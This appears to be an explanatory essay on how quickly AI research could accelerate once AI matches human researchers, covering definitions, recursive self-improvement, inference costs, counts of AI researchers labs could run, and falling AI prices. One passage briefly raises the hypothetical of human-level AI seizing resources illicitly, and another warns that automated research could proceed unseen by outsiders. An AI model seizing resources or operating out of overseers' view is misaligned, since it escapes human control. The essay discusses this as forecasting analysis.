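# From human-level AI to transformative impact: how fast AI research could accelerate once AI matches human researchers

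## What do "human-level AI" and "transformative impact" mean?

Human-level AI is AI that can do every task of a given intellectual job at least as well as a competent human, whatever it costs to run. Transformative impact is change in the economy, in science or in the balance of power on the scale of the industrial revolution. Months, years or decades could separate the two, though people often treat them as one event. The length of the gap depends largely on what the systems cost, and on whether using AI to improve AI makes progress accelerate, continue at the same pace or fade.

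### Which skills, and at what price?

"Human-level" is hard to define precisely. AI Impacts (2014), a reference page from a research group of the same name, defines it as AI that can reproduce roughly everything a human can do, but then raises several hard cases. For example, it is unclear whether machines would count if they replaced every hairdresser but gave slightly worse and much cheaper haircuts, or whether a system would count if it cost ten billion dollars a year to run. Tying the term to a particular job removes some of the vagueness, though not all of it. A system can then be human-level at AI research without being human-level at law.

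One remaining problem, which Katja Grace (2015) described in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, is that skills develop at different rates. A machine that acquires the last human skill will already be far past human level in many others, and Grace gave arithmetic as an example. A current example comes from *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account of AI use inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. Claude Mythos Preview achieved an average speed-up of about 52 times, while a skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Yet Anthropic also reports large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue.

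AI reaches human level in the strict sense only when the last of its skills does, and much may happen before then. Ajeya Cotra's milestones for automating a sector of the economy, quoted in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), are defined by what would happen if the humans or the AIs were removed. At "adequacy", the AIs could just barely keep producing something without humans. At "parity", the sector would lose more by removing its AIs than by removing its humans. At "supremacy", removing the humans would raise productivity. A sector could pass parity while still needing people for a few tasks, and therefore before AI is human-level in the strict sense.

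Grace's other problem with the term "human-level" is that it doesn't specify cost, which matters more for the gap between human-level AI and transformative impact. The term can mean a machine that matches human thinking at any price, or one that does so at the same cost as a human. Grace thought the first could plausibly arrive years before the second and would be much less exciting economically, but that people confused the two because they lacked separate words for them. This is why her title uses such a clumsy phrase. A simpler name for the later point is cost parity, when human-level AI costs no more than the human whose work it matches.

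According to AI Impacts, human-level AI at any price is enough to raise the questions of how people would react to it and whether it might seize resources illicitly. Replacing workers, very fast economic growth and an ordinary commercial build-up of AI research all require AI that costs about as much as a human worker. AI would reach cost parity with different workers at different times, because wages differ. A system that costs $200 for an hour's worth of human work would be a bargain compared with a very highly paid researcher but too expensive to replace a clerk.

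Much confusion about forecasts comes from how their milestones are defined. Expert surveys in 2016 and 2022 were about machines that accomplish "every task better and more cheaply than human workers", so respondents' dates are for machines that have passed cost parity in all jobs, and are little guide to when the first expensive system might appear. Some milestones assume even more. Cunningham quotes Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden's 2025 definition of automated AI research, in which 30 AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, replace each human researcher at an AI company, providing 900 researchers' worth of thinking in place of one. A forecast that counts from this milestone starts when AI researchers are already cheap and plentiful.

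### How much change is transformative?

Economists tend to define transformative impact by a rate of economic growth. Cunningham's list of thresholds includes William Nordhaus's, at 20% a year, and Davidson's, at above 30%, both from 2021. At 20% the economy doubles in just under four years, and at 30% in a little over two and a half. In 2008, Robin Hanson took the ordinary doubling time to be about 15 years and thought that machine intelligence could shorten it to between a week and a month. These rates differ so much that two people who disagree about whether AI will be transformative should first check that they have the same one in mind.

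Growth rates also miss some transformative changes. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace. That would transform the balance of power even if economic output barely changed. Science is another case. Holden Karnofsky's 2021 term PASTA refers to AI that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up scientific and technological progress. The term describes an ability, which could exist for some time before new medicines or materials arrived.

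### Three steps across the gap

The path from human-level AI to transformative impact divides fairly naturally into three parts:

1. **From the first costly system to cheap and numerous ones.** Useful thinking has until lately come almost entirely from human brains, which, as Grace (2026), in *AI: cognitive labor glut + new guys*, observes, made it expensive and slow to scale up. AI turns it into something closer to an industrial product. How much of the product there is depends on its running cost.
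2. **From numerous AI researchers to faster AI progress.** Extra researchers may duplicate one another's work, wait for experiments to finish, or find that the easy ideas have gone.
3. **From faster AI progress to change outside AI.** Laboratory experiments take time, as do building supply chains and satisfying regulators. Chan and colleagues allow that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology very much for these reasons.

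An estimate by Chan and colleagues also shows why the running cost matters so much. They think OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes). In tests on AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a human working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run about 20 million AI researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a factor of ten either way, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of people that frontier AI companies employ.

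But the estimate assumes that expert-level AI will need about as much computation to run as today's systems, and that all the capacity goes to research. If the first human-level AI researcher needed a thousand times as much computation per day of work, the 20 million would shrink to 20,000, which is still a larger research staff than any AI company has. If it needed a million times as much, the company could run 20.

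The three parts can overlap. Faster AI progress makes AI cheaper to run, and AI companies can start using their revenue to buy more chips before growth becomes transformative. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) say this smaller economic loop is clearly already under way.

### How developers build and run a model

A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for any input. Developers set the weights by training. They first have the model predict each next token in an enormous amount of text, adjusting the weights slightly to reduce its errors. Then they have it attempt problems, often in mathematics or programming where a computer can check the answers, and adjust the weights to make successful approaches more likely. A frontier training run can take three months or more. Once it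 is over, the developer can run as many copies of the model as its chips allow, whereas a human expert takes decades to train and can't be copied.

All of this consumes computing power, or compute, and it's useful to separate three uses of it:

- *Training compute* goes into building a model.
- *Inference compute* goes into running it, whether for a customer or for an AI researcher inside the company.
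- *Experiment compute* goes into testing research ideas, mostly by training models that the company never releases.

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 10% of its research and development compute for final training runs and 90% for experiments. They found no public data on how much AI companies spend on inference for research. The missing data matters because an automated research department would need compute for both inference and experiments, and with a fixed stock of chips, using more for one leaves less for the other.

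Progress in AI can come from better hardware, meaning more and better chips, or from better software. Chan and colleagues use "software" to mean nearly everything else: the algorithms, the code, the training data and the way a company organises its research. A company can use a software improvement in its own research almost immediately, whereas new chips depend on manufacturing and construction that typically take years. In a software-driven intelligence explosion, the most dramatic of the scenarios under discussion, better software alone would compress years of AI progress into months or less.

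"Better software" covers at least two kinds of saving. Algorithmic efficiency concerns how little training compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of capability, so doubling it lets the same chips train a more capable model. By one measure in Cunningham and colleagues, algorithms improved enough between 2019 and 2026 to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, at predicting text with one seven-hundredth of the training compute. Inference efficiency concerns how little inference compute a model needs to do a fixed task to a fixed standard, so doubling it lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to weigh the two gains on one scale. A very large number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius, in which case counting researchers understates what a smarter model adds.

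Two measures of capability recur in the evidence. A model's time horizon, developed by the AI evaluation organisation METR, is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would need. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. Cunningham and colleagues use the index in their calculations but note that both measures have flaws.

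### Good's argument

The idea that AI could accelerate its own progress is much older than any of these systems. The statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. The paragraph that made the paper famous, which Eliezer Yudkowsky reproduces in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), defines such a machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argues, the machine could design better machines than people can. He concludes that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and people would never need to invent anything again.

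Good's argument is close to a matter of definition up to the word "unquestionably", but the explosion needs the further premise that a gain in a machine's intelligence brings a large enough gain in its ability to design the next one. Cunningham and colleagues object that this can fail, because ideas may become harder to find faster than the machines become better at finding them, or because some other input may run short. Good also left out the cost of running the machine. If it cost ten billion dollars a year, the machine might well design a better successor, but its owner could hardly afford to run a million copies on the project.

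### Three claims that people run together

Good's process is now called "recursive self-improvement", but the term is nearly useless without a definition because people use it differently. METR identified three uses in a July 2026 note. Some people, including Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, apply it to any feedback from AI capabilities to AI improvement. Others reserve it for AI that improves itself with full autonomy, and still others for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential.

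The meaning of "recursive self-improvement" can vary even in discussions of a single company. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in May that Anthropic saw signs of AI "contributing to speeding up" AI research, and called this recursive self-improvement. A month later, Anthropic defined the term as AI designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and wrote that "we are not there yet". Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, has since distinguished a "prosaic" version, in which AI companies become steadily more productive, from a "maximalist" one, in which AI builds its successor alone.

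It's better to drop the term and ask about three claims separately.

That AI helps AI research is not very remarkable by itself, since better chips have long run better chip-design software. The important thing is how much it helps, which is now considerable in the leading laboratories but hard to measure.

*AI does all of AI research.* Full automation means that AI can do all the work of improving AI without human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues define a related threshold of cost parity for this one occupation. They call it "R&D automatability", and AI reaches it when its improvements at least equal those of human researchers at the same cost. They add that companies could pass this threshold and still employ people because of regulation or slowness to change.

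*Self-sustaining acceleration* is AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in human researchers or computing hardware. The rapid progress of recent years doesn't show that this is happening, because those inputs have been growing rapidly too. One estimate in Cunningham and colleagues is that the total stock of AI chips is growing 3.3-fold a year.

None of these claims implies the next. AI can help with research without fully automating it if there are a few tasks it can't do, such as choosing what to work on. Full automation can

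 happen without lasting acceleration if each improvement is sufficiently harder to find than the last. Acceleration might also start before full automation if partial help were strong enough.

Self-sustaining acceleration does not have to be an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues define an explosion as capabilities going to infinity in finite time, a mathematical limit that no real system could reach, while Chan and colleagues define it as years of progress in months or less. If each doubling of software quality took 95% as long as the one before, progress would be accelerating, but it would take about 45 doublings, a 35-trillion-fold improvement, to reach ten times the original pace. The software might well hit its physical limits first.

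## Would the first human-level AI be too expensive to use widely?

The first human-level AI might well be too expensive for most jobs. But even if ordinary employers couldn't afford it, its developer might still have the money to run thousands of copies, and the developer's own use matters most for the speed of AI progress.

### Ability before affordability

A trained model can often do better if its user spends more inference compute on each task. The model can write out a longer chain of reasoning before it answers, or make many attempts and have a checking program pick the best. Agents, which are models that use tools such as a code editor to carry out a task in many steps, cost more with every step. The first system to manage a given job may therefore be one whose developer spent a lot on each attempt. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern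 in benchmarks, where much of the progress on advanced tests was possible only with more expensive models.

How much this matters depends on whether costs grow faster than task length. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed calculating an "hourly" cost by dividing the cost of running a model on a task at its 50% time horizon by the time a skilled human needs for the same task. If a model's horizon and the cost of such a task both triple, the hourly cost stays the same. If the cost grows faster than the horizon, the newest models become less competitive with people even as they take on longer tasks.

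Ord couldn't use METR's total spending to answer the question, because METR runs each model until its performance stops improving, and often well past that point. He worked instead from a METR chart that plots the time horizon each model reaches against the money spent per task. The line for human engineers is nearly straight, at about $120 an hour. A model's curve climbs steeply at first and then flattens, so its hourly cost is lowest just before diminishing returns set in. At this "sweet spot", Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 cost about $0.40 an hour and OpenAI's o3 cost $40. Near their limits, Grok 4 cost $13 an hour, where its curve began to level off, and o3 cost $350 an hour on tasks of an hour and a half, the longest it could complete with a 50% success rate.

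The customer also pays for failed attempts. If o3 succeeds on half its attempts at tasks of that length, and retries are independent, a successful hour of work costs about $700, not including the cost of checking which attempts succeeded.

Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, which seems about right, or perhaps slightly generous. The chart covers only a few models, all now old. Ord was also puzzled that OpenAI's models looked so expensive compared with the others, and METR had only estimated their prices, so the true costs might be several times lower. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* disputes the broader picture. It distinguishes spending more because the tasks are larger, which also happens with human workers, from spending more on the same task, and concludes that most recent progress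 probably doesn't come from unsustainable spending at run time. Dividing by task length, as Ord does, accounts for the first kind of increase, but it can't show how much of the remaining rise comes from models working close to their limits.

GPT-5's costs suggest that a job can cost as much as paying a human when a model can only just do it, and a small fraction of that when the job is well within the model's range. On Ord's reading, GPT-5 cost $13 an hour on tasks of about 45 minutes and $120 an hour on tasks of two hours. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (October 2025) estimated that an hour's worth of debugging costs $1 to $10 with GPT-5, compared with $50 to $100 for a software engineer.

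### Paying once or paying every time

Developers can, to some extent, choose between a more expensive training run and more expensive use. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) recounts Ord's estimate of this trade-off, which is based on charts that OpenAI published with o1, its early reasoning model. On AIME, a school mathematics competition, using 100 times more inference compute raised o1's score from about 20% to about 80%. Using 100 times more reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, raised it only from about 33% to about 66%. That is roughly half the gain, so matching the improvement from inference would take a second 100-fold increase, or 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning in total.

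Epoch AI is sceptical of Ord's figure of 10,000. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts, and Ord had few points to estimate a slope from. Better algorithms could also change the figure a lot. In one comparison of training methods, at much smaller scales than o1's, the better method's score rose more than twice as steeply. If o1's training curve had been twice as steep, the figure would have been 100, and the two kinds of spending would have been about equally effective.

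Extra training can save money even if it takes a lot of training compute to replace a little inference compute per task, because the developer pays for training once but for inference on every use. If an extra $1 billion of training saved $100 a task, it would pay for itself after ten million tasks. A company that wants one spectacular result doesn't have that volume and should let the model think for longer instead, so early demonstrations will tend to make a new ability look more expensive than it will be in ordinary use. Training can't eliminate inference costs, though. Epoch AI agrees with Ord that reinforcement learning makes harder tasks possible largely by enabling models to make good use of longer outputs, which cost more to generate.

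A high initial price also might not last. In an example from Epoch AI, a job that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it would cost $500 two years later if the fastest price declines continued.

### The bill for five proofs

Mathematics provides unusually good evidence of what AI costs at the edge of its ability. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports tests on 68 unsolved problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Thomas Bloom, who runs a catalogue of such problems, chose ones he considered important and difficult. Models had to write each proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Five models each attempted every problem once, limited to $300 and 72 hours per attempt. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, for $218 and $247, and the other four solved none.

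Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and different set-ups. Astra solved three more problems, and its successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each. But all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five problems solved. The 14 successful attempts cost at most about $5,400 in total, so more than 97% of the money went on failed attempts. Astra made 172 attempts on the other 63 problems, all of which failed.

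At Ord's rate of $120 an hour, $44,000 would buy about nine weeks of a software engineer's time, and few mathematicians could count on settling a problem of this calibre in nine weeks. Some of the money went on translating arguments into Lean, which can be a huge job. When OpenAI's model resolved another Erdős problem, on unit distances, its ordinary proof took 18 pages, while the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines. But the $44,000 included almost nothing for checking, because a computer checked the proofs. In most research a person would have had to go through the failures, and with dozens for each solution, that could easily cost more than the compute.

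Most record results don't come with such complete accounts. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) complain in *FrontierMath Erdős*, the paper behind these tests, that announcements of AI mathematics often omit both the number of attempts and the compute used. The benchmark's page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), lists solutions to 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. It is hard to judge affordability from such a record unless the developer also publishes what the failed attempts cost.

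### Why training implies many copies

The main counterargument is that training takes so much compute that anyone who can train a human-level system can also run many copies of it on the same chips. *Counting AGIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, opens with two versions of this claim. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected the resources used for training to be enough to run "millions of instances", each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, on the clusters projected for about 2027. An earlier estimate for GPT-4 was 300,000 copies, each producing ten words a second.

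A rough calculation shows where numbers like these come from. Training on one token takes about three times as much computation as generating one, because the computer must also work out how to adjust the weights. If a developer trains a model on 10 trillion tokens over three months, the same computers could generate about 30 trillion tokens in the next three months. Chan and colleagues count 500,000 tokens as one day of a researcher's work, so this would equal 60 million days of work, or about 670,000 researchers working every day for those three months.

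In this calculation, the number of copies doesn't depend on the model's size, because a model ten times as large takes about ten times as much computation per token both to train and to run. The argument therefore holds even if human-level AI needs an enormous model, but it is much weaker if human-level AI needs an enormous number of tokens for each day's work, as a system relying on very long reasoning or thousands of attempts would.

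The chips used for training could also run the finished system, which would offset some of the expense. If a developer taught a model to do week-long projects by having it attempt many thousands of them, the developer must already have had enough chips to run thousands of attempts. This argument is weakest when the finished system spends far longer on its work than it did on any task in training.

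In practice, chips usually generate text well below their theoretical speed. Epoch AI assumes they reach between 5% and 30% of it. A developer that rents its chips also has to keep paying for them after training, although one that had just demonstrated human-level AI could probably raise the money.

### From tokens to researchers

Chan and colleagues' figure of 20 million AI researchers at OpenAI is based on the company's capacity to run models rather than on a training run. They divided 10¹³ tokens a day by the same 500,000 tokens per researcher-day. The method comes from Epoch AI, which estimated both quantities in more than one way. To estimate the supply of tokens, Epoch AI started with the equivalent of 480,000 H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, which was about 44% of OpenAI's compute. These could perform roughly 10²⁵ arithmetic operations a day. GPT-5 probably needed 100 billion to 600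 billion operations per token, which gives between 10 trillion and 100 trillion tokens a day. As a check, Epoch AI also estimated the supply from usage. About 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day at 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter as many tokens again for other software that used the model, comes to 20 trillion. Epoch AI's median estimate was 19 trillion.

The number of tokens in a day's work is harder to estimate. People think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens in eight hours. At that rate, 19 trillion tokens would match the output of 80 million workers. But a GPT-5 token may accomplish less than a token of human thought. On METR's tasks, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for each hour of human work, which implies only 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Combining the two approaches gave a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about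 300 million.

Two cruder methods give lower numbers. If a human-level AI worker needed 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is what some estimates give for the human brain, OpenAI's chips could run only about 100,000 such workers. Milkweed estimates in *Compute as People* that, on tasks models can already do, half an hour on an H100 replaces an hour of expert labour. At that rate, 480,000 chips running day and night would do the work of about 2.9 million experts working eight-hour days. Chan and colleagues' estimate of 20 million is therefore within the reasonable range, but towards the high end.

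A system that matched a good researcher's daily work might need far more than 500,000 tokens. The table shows how this would change the price and the number of researchers, using the $10 per million output tokens that Epoch AI assumed for GPT-5 and ignoring charges for input.

| Tokens per researcher-day | Cost per hour of work | Researchers, using all 10¹³ tokens a day | Researchers, using a tenth |
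|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | $0.63 | 20 million | 2 million |
| 100 million (200 times as many) | $125 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 500 million (1,000 times) | $625 | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| 5 billion (10,000 times) | $6,250 | 2,000 | 200 |

At 200 times the original assumption, AI costs about as much as Ord's software engineer. At 1,000 times, it costs five times as much as the engineer, and few employers would want it. Yet the 20,000 AIs that OpenAI could run would outnumber the roughly 10,000 people Epoch AI thought all the frontier AI companies employed in 2025. The first human-level AI could therefore be too expensive for most employers and still be numerous.

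The last column matters because customers would need most of the capacity. With only a tenth of the capacity on research, the 20,000 would fall to 2,000, a substantial addition to the staff that wouldn't far outnumber it. The *Compute Forecast* for the scenario *AI 2027* is far more optimistic. It projects that a leading company will be running about 1 million superintelligent AIs at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027, using only 6% of its compute. That projection relies on large gains in algorithmic efficiency beforehand and on chips designed for inference.

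Epoch AI's *Our latest work* also reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, so an estimate from 2025 is probably too low for OpenAI in late 2026. The more serious problem is that these are counts of workers for tasks AI can already do. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own real work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, and running more copies wouldn't necessarily fix that.

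### Why the first use may be internal

Even cheap human-level AI could be scarce at first. Epoch AI's median estimate is 7 million digital workers, while the world workforce is hundreds of times larger. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that all the AI chip memory manufacturers will have shipped by the end of 2027 could support 33 million to 171 million frontier agents at once, or billions if they used efficient open models. When capacity is short, the price depends on what other users would pay as well as on the running cost. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that a shortage would drive up the price of the most capable models for those willing to pay, while everyday users would move to smaller ones.

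The highest bidder could easily be the developer. An engineer's wage is a poor guide to what research is worth to an AI company, because a good idea improves the use of everything else the company buys. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year. A discovery that saved 1% of that would be worth about $400 million a year. An AI researcher that cost $625 an hour and worked eight hours a day for 250 days would cost $1.25 million, so the saving would pay for 320 such researchers. Revenue per employee, which was roughly $14 million at Anthropic and $6.5 million at OpenAI in May 2026, also suggests that a researcher could be worth far more than an engineer's wage, though these are averages and one more researcher might add much less.

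An AI company also can't hire 20,000 more first-rate researchers at short notice, however much it offers, but to add that many AI researchers it only needs enough chips. If it owns the chips, the direct cost is lower than the list price, although it gives up what customers would have paid for the same capacity.

Chan and colleagues give several other reasons to expect AI research to be among the first kinds of work AI automates. The work is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success, AI companies know their own workflows better than anyone else's, and automating them would bring a large competitive advantage. AI companies already use their newest systems internally before releasing them. A company could therefore use a human-level AI researcher for some time before selling access to it, and Chan and colleagues warn that substantial automation could happen without outsiders being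 able to see it.

A company might still not use all its chips to run AI researchers. Customers pay for much of the compute, and an AI researcher with no chips left for its experiments may not be worth $625 an hour, or even $125.

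## How fast does the cost of running a given level of AI fall?

The cost of using AI to do a given task to a given standard has recently fallen by somewhere between 5- and 13-fold a year. Published estimates of the fall in AI prices range much more widely, from 7% to 900-fold a year, largely because they measure different things. The price per token is what a provider charges for each unit of text. The price of a completed task also depends on how many tokens the model uses, so a model that reasons at length can cost more per task even if each token is cheaper. The cost of running the newest model at its best has been rising, because better results have needed larger models and longer reasoning.

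The price per token can rise even as the cost of a task falls. Epoch AI found that in April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. The cost of reaching that score fell only about threefold, so each token must have cost nearly three times as much.

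### The price of a token

Providers rarely cut the price of a model once it is on sale. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and found that the price of a given model fell by about 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Most of the improvement in capability per dollar came from new models, which tended to cost about as much as the older models they surpassed.

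Zhu combined scores from 64 benchmarks into one capability scale and estimated that the price of a token at constant capability fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. An earlier OECD price index, which Zhu cites, fell about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025, or about 58% a year.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) grouped models by market tier and found that token prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models (a 1.9-fold fall per year) and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones (1.6-fold). These rates understate how quickly a given level of capability became cheaper, because an economy model in 2026 is far more capable than one in 2023.

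The much larger figures come from tracking the price of the cheapest model that reaches a certain score. Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI did this for six benchmarks in 2025 and found that prices fell by between 9- and 900-fold a year. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Their data ran from April 2023 to March 2025, and the fastest falls came in the last year of that period, so they were unsure whether those would persist.

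Epoch AI followed the cheapest model, but that explains only part of the gap between its figures and Zhu's. When Zhu also tracked the lowest price among models that would have ranked in the top quarter in January 2025, it fell only 2.3-fold a year. The two analyses also cover different periods, and Epoch AI's includes the early days of the market.

The rate also depends on which models people use. Zhu found that the cost of a given capability fell sevenfold a year across 56 models with usage records from one marketplace in 2025, or about 22-fold when models that processed more tokens are given more weight. The sample is small and possibly unusual, but it suggests that an average over every model on sale may miss much of the fall in cost that customers experience.

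### The price of a finished task

The price of finished work is more useful than either kind of token price for understanding the gap between human-level AI and transformative impact. Gundlach and colleagues estimated this price by multiplying the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price per token available at the time, which they found on archived web pages. They then used data from April 2024 to November 2025 to estimate how the cost of a given score changed, including only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost.

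On GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, the cost of a given level of performance fell 5.3-fold a year (90% interval 2.4 to 11.5). On competition mathematics it fell 11.7-fold a year (5.3 to 25.9). The central estimate for SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software problems, was 4.7-fold, but it came from only 13 data points and the interval includes no fall. This uncertainty matters because software work is much closer to AI research than answering science questions is.

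The newest series, which Epoch AI reported in September 2026, shows the price of AI falling slightly faster, at 13-fold a year. According to Zhu, the underlying work by Luke Emberson and David Roodman tracks the cheapest way to reach each level of performance since 2023, choosing among models, reasoning settings and token budgets. This is closer to what a careful buyer would do than always using a model's default setting, but it also favours any model that happens to do unusually well on the tests for its price.

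Zhu's attempt to measure task prices is too weak to show that they aren't falling, though it is sometimes cited as evidence of that. His three series give a rise of 36% a year from April 2025, a rise of 120% from September 2025, and a fall of 38% from March 2026, and all of their intervals include zero. The main problem is that Zhu applied token counts from a single round of measurements in summer 2026 to every earlier month. The series also cover only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier. Zhu published a per-task result in August 2026 and withdrew it in November.

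### Why the newest model still gets more expensive

Although the cost of reaching a fixed score fell, Gundlach and colleagues found that running the best available model on their benchmarks became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year. In an extreme case from late 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

The cost of achieving a record score can rise even as the price of inference falls. If the price falls tenfold, but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much inference, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. On GPQA Diamond, scores improved only about half as fast when Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running the benchmark constant. Spending mattered much less for mathematics and software, perhaps because reinforcement learning had improved those skills without adding as much to the cost of each run.

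Larger models and longer reasoning must explain most of this increase. Redwood Research's explanation for rising costs, that models are taking on larger tasks, doesn't apply because the benchmark questions stayed the same. Ord estimates that over seven years, leading models grew 4,000-fold in parameters and about 100,000-fold in tokens generated per task. Multiplying the two gives up to 400 million times as much computation per task, though the increase is smaller for the many newer models that use only some of their parameters for each token. The tasks in Ord's comparison also grew, from a few seconds of human work to a few hours.

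### What would continue with a fixed stock of chips

An AI company running its own AI researchers benefits from some causes of falling prices more than others. Gundlach and colleagues split the fall into the effects of better chips, better software and thinner profit margins. To remove the effect of margins, they looked separately at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. They then divided out the effect of better chips, which they took to be a 30% annual fall in the cost of a given amount of computation.

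For GPQA Diamond, the 5.3-fold annual fall breaks down into about 1.4-fold from chips, 3.2-fold from software and 1.15-fold from margins. For competition mathematics, chips and software contribute about as much as they do for GPQA Diamond, which leaves 2.5-fold for margins. I would be cautious about this last number, because closed developers may have improved their software faster than open ones, and the calculation would count the difference as a fall in margins.

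If a company's stock of chips were fixed, only software improvements would keep lowering the cost for long. Better chips wouldn't help because the company couldn't install them. Margins can fall only until the price equals the cost, and they don't affect a developer that runs its own models.

Software improvements reduce the cost of a task in several ways:

- Developers can train a small model to imitate the reasoning of a large one, which is called distillation.
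- They can train a model to reason more concisely, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.
- They can serve the same model more efficiently, for example by having a small model draft several tokens for the large one to check together.

Even the 3.2-fold figure may be too high for a world with fixed hardware. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that developers can use extra training compute to make inference cheaper, through distillation or by training a small model for longer than usual. He cites an estimate that 10 to 100 times more training compute can cut inference compute about tenfold. Gundlach and colleagues adjusted for cheaper chips but not for this extra training, which, with a fixed stock of chips, would leave less compute for experiments and for running the AI researchers.

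Chips may also have improved by more than their gain in raw arithmetic. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6-fold. If much of the difference came from chips better suited to inference, software would account for less of the improvement.

Tadepalli's own estimate is lower, at 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. He gave half the weight to the 3.2-fold figure and the other half to three estimates of training efficiency, which cover longer periods but don't measure inference directly. Chan and colleagues write that, at the current pace, efficiency improvements would multiply a fully automated research workforce 100-fold "over months or years". A 100-fold increase would take five years at 2.5-fold a year, and a little over two at 7.5-fold. Reaching 100-fold within months would require a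 rate near the top of Epoch AI's old range for token prices, or AI that speeds up the improvements.

### From first demonstration to cost parity

If the cost of running an AI system falls by the same factor every year, the number of years until it matches the human cost is log(starting cost / human cost) / log(annual factor). A system that starts at 100 times the human cost matches it in 4.2 years if the cost falls 3-fold a year, 2.0 years if it falls 10-fold and 1.2 years if it falls 50-fold. The table is based on the assumption that wages stay constant.

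| Annual fall in cost | Comparable estimate | Years from 10 times human cost | Years from 100 times | Years from 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | Zhu, tokens at constant capability | 4.5 | 9.0 | 13.5 |
| 3-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, software only | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 10-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, upper end for tasks | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 13-fold | Epoch AI, tasks | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
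| 50-fold | Near Epoch AI's 40-fold for GPT-4-level science | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

If the cost of running a given level of AI falls 10-fold a year, a tenfold error in the estimated starting cost changes the date when AI costs the same as a human by only one year. The hypothetical AI researcher that cost $625 an hour, about five times as much as a software engineer, would cost the same as the engineer in 18 months if costs fell 3-fold a year, and in about nine months if they fell 10-fold.

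These are dates for the cost of running the system, and the price could lag behind if chips were scarce.

### Would a new human level get cheaper as quickly?

The cost of running a given level of AI may fall unusually fast at first. Gundlach and colleagues found that it fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest. The first model to reach a new level is often large and wasteful, so developers have many easy ways to cut costs. By the time a level is old, they have already made most of the easy savings. Applying the 31-fold rate for several years would therefore probably overestimate the fall, while applying the rate for old, easy levels could underestimate it in the first year.

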